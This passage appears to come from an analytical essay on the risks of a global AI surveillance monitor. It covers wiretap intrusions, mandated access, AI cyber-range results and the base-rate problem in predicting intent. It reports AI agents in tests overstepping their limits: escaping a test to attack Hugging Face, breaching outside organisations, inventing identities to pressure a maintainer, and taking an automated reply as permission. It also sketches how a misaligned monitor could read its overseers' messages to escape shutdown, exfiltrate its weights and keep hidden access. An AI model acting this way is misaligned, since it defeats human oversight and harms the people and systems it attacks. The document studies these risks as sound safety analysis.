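Ericsson, which had made the exchanges, designed two separate programs for wiretaps. The tapping software duplicates a customer's calls and sends the copy to the police, and the management program keeps a list of requested taps. An auditor can compare that list with the taps that are running to find any that nobody requested. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the tapping software anyway. The exchanges could then tap calls, but there was no list of requests for an auditor to check.

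Prevelakis and Spinellis use testimony to the Greek parliament and technical documents to reconstruct what followed. In the days before the Olympic Games opened in August 2004, unknown intruders installed their own software on three exchanges. The software was about 6,500 lines long and altered 29 blocks of code. When one of roughly 100 targeted customers made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to a "shadow" mobile phone, along with text messages containing information such as location. The targets included the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

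To avoid detection, the intruders' software kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the exchange's memory and apparently removed itself from the list of running programs. Typing an innocuous command followed by six spaces switched off both the log and the alarm that should have gone off when the log stopped. The taps went unnoticed for over five months, until the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson investigated the failed messages and found the software. Vodafone removed it on 8 March, which almost certainly warned the intruders. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible.

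The affair counts against Bostrom's idea of building a surveillance system early and leaving it mostly idle. The tapping software was dangerous partly because Vodafone wasn't using it, so nobody was checking it. According to Spinellis, the security researcher Matt Blaze concluded that interception equipment inside a network becomes an inviting target.

It also shows where to keep the records of a monitor's activity. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate computer with its own software, so that intruders who control the exchange cannot alter the evidence. Overseers of a global monitor would need to log its queries on machines it could not reach, and so would have to exempt those machines from a system meant to reach everything.

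A much larger intrusion into telephone networks became public in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group may have spent months inside the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). The number of American telecoms companies affected later rose to at least nine, and Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) describes a two-year campaign. The group hit organisations in more than 80 countries, according to an FBI advisory cited in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

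Official statements support the claim that the hackers obtained wiretap data, but they do not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. In a joint statement with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were just one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). EPIC, which campaigns against mandated access, goes further and says that the hack succeeded by exploiting those systems.

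The accounts of Salt Typhoon do not report that anyone altered calls or shut networks down, so it is mostly evidence about the value of reading communications. None of the four cases involved a misaligned AI. CrowdStrike made a mistake, and people carried out the operations in the other three. But the cases show what monitoring equipment can do when whoever controls it makes a mistake or has bad intentions.

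### Seeing everything and controlling nothing

In principle a monitor could see everything and control nothing. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, makes this exact. Let x be a list of n numbers describing the state of a system, u the inputs that somebody applies to it, and y the measurements that somebody takes. A linear system follows

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

where the matrix A describes how the system changes when left alone, B how the inputs affect it, and C what the measurements pick up. The system is observable if someone who knows A, B, C and the inputs can work out the whole state by watching y for a while. It is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other. Rudolf Kálmán gave tests for both around 1960:

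observable if and only if the stacked matrix [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] has rank n

controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n

Observability depends only on A and C, and controllability depends only on A and B, so setting B to zero removes all control without changing observability.

If a train's state is its position and speed, a camera that measures only position makes the train observable, because two positions a second apart give the speed. The camera's owner has no connection to the engine, so for the owner, B and the rank of the controllability matrix are both zero. A driver with a throttle and a speedometer but no windows or map can move the train anywhere but cannot work out where it is.

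The train also shows how a camera might gain control after all. Suppose the driver brakes whenever the camera's software reports an obstacle. Let r be the software's reports, and suppose that the driver responds to them by a fixed rule, u = Kr. The train now follows

dx/dt = Ax + BKr

and the software has an input matrix of its own, BK. It still has no connection to the engine, but it can stop the train by reporting a cow that isn't there. A global monitor's reports work in the same way if officials act on them routinely. How much they would have to do for a takeover to succeed depends on the police, drones and other means of enforcement at their disposal. If officials check the reports against independent evidence, K gets smaller. If they ignore the reports altogether, K is zero and the monitor is useless.

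Engineers can come close to setting B to zero in hardware. A passive optical tap splits off some of the light in a fibre cable and sends it to a second receiver. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction, typically because one end has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. Nuclear power stations use data diodes to send readings to office networks without giving anyone on those networks a route back in. Software on the receiving end, however capable, cannot send a command through a fibre that has no transmitter at that end.

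One-way links have drawbacks for a global monitor. Ordinary internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, so a data diode needs special software on each side, and the sender may never learn that something went missing. The monitor also could not turn a camera or request a sharper picture, and Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon depends on such requests. People would have to relay each request by another route, which might take too long if there are only hours of warning.

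Encrypted messages are harder to monitor, because a cable tap collects them in a form that the monitor cannot read. To read them, it needs software on the phone, which somebody has to write and update. The monitor's builders could give this job to a separate organisation and send the results to the monitor through a data diode. The monitor would then have only read access, but the organisation would have write access to billions of phones. Whether dividing access this way is safer depends on whether the monitor could influence or deceive the people who run the organisation.

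### What reading alone would give a hostile system

Even read-only access would reveal where people were. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole large amounts of data on where, when and with whom people communicated, and sometimes intercepted audio and text, according to The Record. Location records can show which engineers maintain a power station and which judge visits a clinic. Someone planning a takeover would want the first for sabotage and the second for blackmail.

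Passwords are more dangerous, because they turn read access to one system into write access to another. A camera that can see a keyboard can record the passwords people type, and anyone who can read text messages can read the login codes that banks send. A monitor behind a perfect data diode could not use a password itself, but it might hide the password in a report to an accomplice. Most practical monitors would also have some ordinary connection to the outside world. Banks and companies could reduce this risk by replacing passwords with physical security keys, which never reveal a reusable secret.

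Read access also gives early warning. A spy who can read the FBI's surveillance files can learn which of his colleagues it is watching, and can tell them to stop or leave. According to a notice to Congress that the Associated Press obtained, the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on 17 February 2026 on a system that held personal information about people under investigation and the results of court-ordered surveillance, including records of the numbers that particular lines had dialled. The FBI used the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants, according to Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (2026). The bureau later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). In November the FBI was investigating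 another apparent hack, of its national law enforcement database, according to the Associated Press' *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026).

A misaligned monitor would get the same advantage over its overseers. If two officials discussed switching it off, it could read their messages before they decided anything, and behave well until they dropped the idea. To prevent this, the officials would need a way to talk that the monitor could not observe, such as a shielded room with no phones. The room would leave a gap in the monitoring that a plotter inside the government could use, as would a ban on keeping files about overseers. The officials could narrow the gap by logging who enters the room.

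In the Salt Typhoon hack, a foreign power had access to American telephone networks for perhaps two years and recorded calls of very senior political figures, without gaining control of the country. This suggests that reading communications is far from enough for a takeover. But the foreign power was presumably seeking intelligence, and it had much less data than a global monitor would have. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a hostile actor can read communications unnoticed for a long time than that it can do little harm by doing so.

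### The argument over mandated access

Governments and security researchers have argued for decades about whether companies should have to build in access for the police. The best-known case against it is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other computer scientists and security experts. It responded to officials who wanted a way to read encrypted messages with a warrant.

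They argue that such access would undo forward secrecy, in which devices delete each encryption key soon after using it so that a thief who steals a phone's current keys cannot read last year's messages. If the police might need those messages, somebody has to keep the means of reading them. Mandated access would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to bugs, and whoever holds the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. The Athens affair had already shown something similar on a small scale, and after Salt Typhoon some experts called for regulators to rethink CALEA.

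Client-side scanning is meant to detect forbidden material without weakening encryption. Software on the phone checks messages or pictures before the phone encrypts them, and reports any that match a list. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs this way for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to its cloud service, but it abandoned the plan the following year. Many of the same experts objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that the scanner could search for anything once somebody changed the list, and that users would have no good way to find out what was on it. The scanner is privileged software with a list that somebody else can update remotely, and a global monitor would need something very like it to read encrypted messages.

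Defenders of access reply that critics treat every scheme as if it were the worst. In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. The encryption would stay intact, no master key would exist, and the company would have to take part each time. In 2022 they argued that client-side scanning could also be made reasonably safe, for example by having child-protection groups in several countries agree on the list of material to scan for. They pointed out that people are also harmed if nothing changes.

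Defenders can also blame Salt Typhoon on the telephone companies' poor security rather than on CALEA. The Federal Communications Commission took roughly this view in January 2025, when it ruled that the law requires carriers to protect their networks against intruders. EPIC supported the ruling, although it dislikes mandated wiretap systems. The commission withdrew the ruling that November.

The defenders' case is strongest for narrow access, which requires a named suspect, a warrant and a company's cooperation each time. Those requirements make it hard to turn the system against a whole population. A global monitor could not work within those limits, because it has to watch everyone continuously to find people whom nobody yet suspects. So somebody could agree with Levy and Robinson about police wiretaps and still reject the access that a global monitor needs.

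The critics worry mainly about outsiders stealing the keys, so their arguments apply only partly to a misaligned monitor. Better security might keep outsiders away, but it would do little against a monitor that already holds the keys with everyone's permission. Mandates also work only on companies and governments that comply, and those that refuse may have the most to hide.

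## Breaking into systems that do not cooperate

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed such weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. A global monitor would most need to see laboratories like these, but the people running them would not let it in, so it would have to break in or leave them unmonitored.

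### Who would refuse access

A government with a secret weapons programme can keep its scientists off commercial phones and cloud services, so companies that comply with access laws would have little to pass on. Spies and satellites might still find the programme, but a monitor may have only days to find it, and Biopreparat, a Soviet bioweapons programme, stayed largely hidden for about 15 years.

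Private groups can avoid mandated access by buying devices from companies that don't comply. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that became popular with organised criminals. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked the phones and copied messages for more than two months, until the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. By 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests from the operation.

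A rogue AI, meaning one that operates outside its developer's control, may run on computers whose owners don't know it is there. Even a cooperative developer may not know what its own systems are doing. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps with little supervision, attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A monitor that relied on developers to report their own rogue systems would have learned about these agents a week after the attack ended.

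### How well AI can break in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Models' results improved very quickly during 2026.

| Range | Target | Defences | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A corporate network, in 32 steps | None active | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 for a newer version in May. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
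| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | None active | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company's research systems | Hardened, with automated protection but no human or AI responders | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalize models for actions that would normally set off alarms. The models also started inside the network. In April, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. But AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended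 networks once someone had given it access to them.

AISI then spent five months preparing Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody deliberately planted a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

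But Zero Energy had no defenders watching the network and trying to throw the models out. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. All 23 successful runs attacked this same network, so although they show that the models weren't merely lucky, they don't show how many other networks the models could take over.

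AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

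AISI also tests models on shorter, self-contained tasks, rates each task by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Estimates at the top of the scale are unreliable because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

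Spending more on each attack also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers AISI's first two ranges, finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model uses while it works adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. A monitor with a government's budget could spend far more per target than AISI did.

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities uses a different standard. It classes a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws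 in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and had produced working attacks on both.

OpenAI was judging its own model, but an outside evaluator also found that the model could discover serious flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a successful attack on part of a common browser, though the test setup had disabled one of the browser's main protections. An attacker can also obtain browsers and operating systems and study them at leisure. A secret laboratory's network is harder to study in advance, and nobody has published a test against one.

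AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards when it ran Zero Energy, and the builders of a global monitor would have to do the same for it to break into uncooperative systems. The results are therefore a better guide to what a monitor could do than to what a member of the public could do with these models, since the public doesn't have access to them without safeguards.

### When agents under test attacked real systems

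The ranges leave open whether models can break into real organisations. In 2026 several did so without anyone asking them to.

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and reached the platform's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

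On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests dated back to April and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

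AISI had its own incident while running one challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused, and all the attempts failed.

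It's harder to tell how well these agents understood that they were breaking rules. OpenAI points out that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was unsure when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how much it believed the scenario was fictional.

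AISI therefore studied the behaviour in a simulation that put no live systems at risk, with the cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then changed the wording of the task to restrict the models explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still attacked others occasionally. It often asked permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

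OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite ranking. To test for the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face, the company gave models very hard tasks with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be correct. OpenAI had drawn on the Hugging Face incident when it prepared Astra, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct while still committing another. Astra may also have completed more attacks in AISI's simulation partly because it is better at them, though AISI also reports a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity.

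The agents in these incidents seem to have pursued ordinary test goals by means that nobody had authorised. The published accounts do not describe any of them trying to seize power, but the same behaviour would still be worrying in a global monitor, whose job would give it many more opportunities for it.

An AI company can recognise such behaviour because its agents have no legitimate reason to be in Hugging Face's database. A global monitor would have standing permission to break into laboratories, ministries and phones, so one more break-in would not look suspicious. Its overseers would lose a warning sign, as Garrabrant fears they would when an AI's work requires it to think about people. They could insist on approving each break-in, as judges approve search warrants. But with thousands of targets and only hours to act, they would be tempted to automate the approvals.

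### What intrusion would add to a takeover

A system that can break into computers can gain access that nobody gave it. A misaligned system's most obvious use for this ability would be to copy itself somewhere its operators could not switch it off. It would have to move its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off its operators' computers, find other computers powerful enough to run them, start the copy and keep it running.

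AISI has tested parts of this process separately. Its 2025 RepliBench evaluations cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. Models at the time could do many of these tasks, such as renting cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In December 2025 AISI reported on two years of research covering more than 30 advanced systems. It had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown such behaviour spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI thought self-replication was unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

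These evaluations predate Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so they probably understate what current models can do. But one obstacle, the largest models' need for specialised servers, has little to do with skill. A million hacked laptops would be poorly suited to running such a model, and the owner of a data centre may notice that somebody else is using it.

Stolen money could pay for servers instead. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. That would pay for nearly nine million attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Attacks on real organisations may cost much more, but even at a hundred times the price, the money would cover nearly 90,000 of them.

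A monitor would gain persistence, or lasting access, by doing its job. To watch a secret laboratory for years, it would have to stay inside the laboratory's computers unnoticed. If it turned against its overseers, it would already have hidden access to many of the world's most sensitive systems, some of which might control power stations or factories. In May 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

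As with person models, intrusion could be too unreliable for global monitoring and still help a takeover. Suppose there are N secret laboratories and the system has an independent chance p of getting into each one. Then

chance of getting into all of them = pᴺ

chance of getting into at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If break-ins at different laboratories are independent, a monitor with a 90 per cent chance of getting into each of 50 laboratories has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting into them all. A much weaker system, with a 10 per cent chance at each, has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Real targets are not independent, because many use the same software, so getting into all of them or none of them is more likely than under independence. A takeover would probably need more than one break-in.

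### What defenders can do

AI helps defenders too. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at about 152 dollars per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. They used much weaker models than those of late 2026. ITPro reports that two pilot schemes in Britain have since used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems.

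Defenders have some natural advantages, because they can read their own source code, watch their own networks and disconnect a machine that behaves strangely. But a fix protects only the computers that receive it. A British monitoring service has helped cut the time for fixing known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but many have old equipment that nobody can fix.

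A monitor's builders would not have these tools to themselves for long. In AISI's tests, one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the most advanced models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A misaligned monitor might therefore face defenders with tools nearly as good as its own. The skill of breaking into systems will also spread whether or not anyone builds a monitor, but a monitor would have permission to use that skill everywhere, along with the hidden access it had already built up.

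Some systems will remain hard to reach because they have no outside connection, but even these are not entirely safe. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009, probably after somebody carried it in. It appears to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

As the Iranian case suggests, damaging a system is much easier than keeping control of it. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. A takeover has to be irreversible, so a misaligned system would have to stay hidden, return faster than people could remove it, or stop them from trying, perhaps by physical force. A monitor would be better placed than the hackers in Ukraine, because it could strike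 many countries at once and disrupt the phones and payments that repair crews rely on. But AISI's ranges end when the model gains control of the target, so they don't test whether it could keep control against people determined to take it back.

Strong defences would also hinder a well-behaved monitor. For years the US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for spying instead of telling Microsoft about it. After hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, others used it in 2017 to spread WannaCry, an attack that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The operators of a global monitor would have the same reason to keep flaws secret, because each one they reported would close a way into some hidden laboratory. They could not easily protect hospitals while keeping laboratories open to the monitor, since both run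 much of the same software.

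## Predicting what people intend to do

A monitor that could read every laboratory's files would still have to work out which staff meant to do harm. Detectives and juries make such judgements about a few suspects at a time, but a global monitor would have to make them about everyone.

### Detecting, forecasting and inferring

Suppose a student called Tomas orders DNA that could form part of a dangerous virus. A monitor might detect from his orders and lab work that he is already assembling the virus. It might have forecast months earlier that he would begin. Or it might infer what he wants the virus for, since he could be working on a vaccine.

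Bostrom's design depends mainly on detecting preparations. He says that whether states could do this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. If Tomas's work looks exactly like vaccine research, somebody or something has to infer his aims as well as detect the work.

Turchin also wants his AI Police to predict what potential terrorists will do and stop them before they act. The New Orleans programme he cites looked for potential offenders rather than crimes in progress. Forecasts give the most warning, but they are the easiest to get wrong, because the person may not have decided anything yet.

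### Looking for one person in a million

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property in question, before any evidence about individuals is considered. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,000 among eight billion people. Suppose the monitor has a test that flags 99 per cent of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people (its specificity). No known test of intentions is close to this accurate. The monitor's test would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of innocent people, or about eight million, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

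The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the odds before a flag are about 1 to 1,000,000, and a flag multiplies them by 0.99/0.001 = 990. That is very strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 1,010.

Bostrom imagines states jailing anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If the states caught 99 per cent of plotters, keeping to that ratio would require them to correctly clear about 99.99 per cent of innocent people. They would still jail about 792,000 innocent people, compared with roughly 11 million prisoners in the world today, and miss 80 plotters. Bostrom also mentions a milder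 policy of barring weak suspects from the equipment and materials needed for an attack. This would harm innocent people much less, but it would not work for a weapon made from things found in every kitchen.

These figures describe a single round of testing, but a monitor that watches people continuously tests them again every day. If its mistakes on different days were independent, it would produce another eight million false alarms each day. In practice it would probably keep flagging many of the same people, such as virologists and crime novelists. That would reduce the number of innocent people affected, but it would be very unpleasant for those flagged repeatedly.

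Designers could reduce the false alarms by testing flagged people again. The table assumes that every test is as good as the one above, that the tests' errors are independent, and that the monitor acts only against people flagged by every test.

| Number of tests | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,920 | 80 | about 8 million |
| 2 | 7,841 | 159 | about 8,000 |
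| 3 | 7,762 | 238 | about 8 |

The false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor misses more plotters, because a plotter who passes any one of the tests is cleared. The tests must also use different evidence, or their mistakes won't be independent. If Tomas's DNA order set off the first test, another program that analyzes the same order will probably make the same mistake. A useful second test might involve reading his private messages, searching his computer, or having a stranger offer to help him and seeing how he responds.

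A low base rate therefore gives designers a reason to infer much more about people's minds than the first test needed, and to break into more of their devices. It also gives them a reason to automate investigations, since police officers could not look closely into eight million cases. An automated investigator would have to question people, invent cover stories and decide whom to approach next, so training it to do this well would also train it to deceive people.

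Nobody could easily check how many plotters such a system missed. Suppose a trial includes n known plotters and the system catches them all. If it misses a fraction m of plotters on average, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once m exceeds about 3/n. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 known plotters, all of them caught. Very few people have ever tried to destroy a city, and the ones the police know about may have been unusually careless.

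### Whether there are that many plotters

Critics of Bostrom's argument can reply that would-be destroyers are much rarer than one in a million, and less competent than he fears. Most terrorists want something, such as territory, that ending civilisation would not get them, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably worse at organising. They would also need knowledge and materials that hardly anyone has now. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody.

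Bostrom answers that a sufficiently easy weapon would not require much competence. He also thinks more people would be willing to use it once an attack had made the idea famous. This is plausible for his imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, but less convincing for weapons that still take years of training. Nobody knows which kind future technology will produce.

If the critics are right, the case for a monitor is weaker, but building one is no easier. If one person in 100 million were a plotter, there would be 80 plotters in the world. The same test would miss about one of them and still flag eight million innocent people, so about one flag in 100,000 would be correct. Incompetent plotters would be easier to catch, but ordinary police already catch many of them.

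### How predictable people's lives are

The best-known attempt to measure how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. A long-running study had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child and collected nearly 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They compared 160 teams' predictions with the actual outcomes, which the teams had not seen.

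The predictions were poor. The best ones accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning model.

Those teams worked before modern LLMs existed and had data on only a few thousand families. Savcisens and colleagues later trained life2vec, a model with the same general design as an LLM, on Danish government records covering about six million people. The records list events such as a change of job or a hospital diagnosis. The model predicted which people would die within the next four years about 11 per cent better than rival methods. The improvement is real but not dramatic, and deaths are far more common than plots and much easier to predict from medical records.

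Poor predictions could come from weak models or from chance in people's lives. A standard formula separates the two. Let Y be what happens to somebody, X what the model knows about the person, and f(X) its prediction. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

where E means an average over people. The last term is the model's own error, which better methods or more examples could reduce. The term before it measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. No model can reduce that variation without more information about them, and whatever would remain after collecting all possible information is chance.

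Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families at length to find out why predictions had gone wrong. Some important facts were missing from the survey or recorded too crudely, and some events happened after the last survey but before the outcome. There were also too few families to learn complicated patterns from. A global monitor would have much less trouble with missing facts, because it would watch people every day instead of interviewing them every few years. But it would have hardly any past attempts at mass destruction to learn from.

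Chance also matters less as an attack gets closer. Nobody could tell from Tomas's childhood that he would meet a persuasive fanatic on a train, but by the week before an attack he has met the fanatic, bought the equipment and started work. A monitoring system can therefore detect many preparations that it could not have forecast years earlier, so the unpredictability of people's lives is a much bigger problem for Turchin's scheme than for Bostrom's.

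### What AI forecasters can do

AI has become much better at predicting public events. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

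*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus outscored bots in four successive quarterly contests up to mid-2025, although one of the leads was not statistically significant. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own questions.

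On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024, made by people working largely alone, although teams forecast better. It adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, so newer systems might also be copying the market. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and plans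 a new round this autumn.

The Metaculus Cup doesn't have that problem, because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time. But the human entrants may not have been the world's best, and the contest covered only about four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company calls such victories "exhibition results" but thinks AI now forecasts almost as well as skilled people. That seems about right for public events over a few months.

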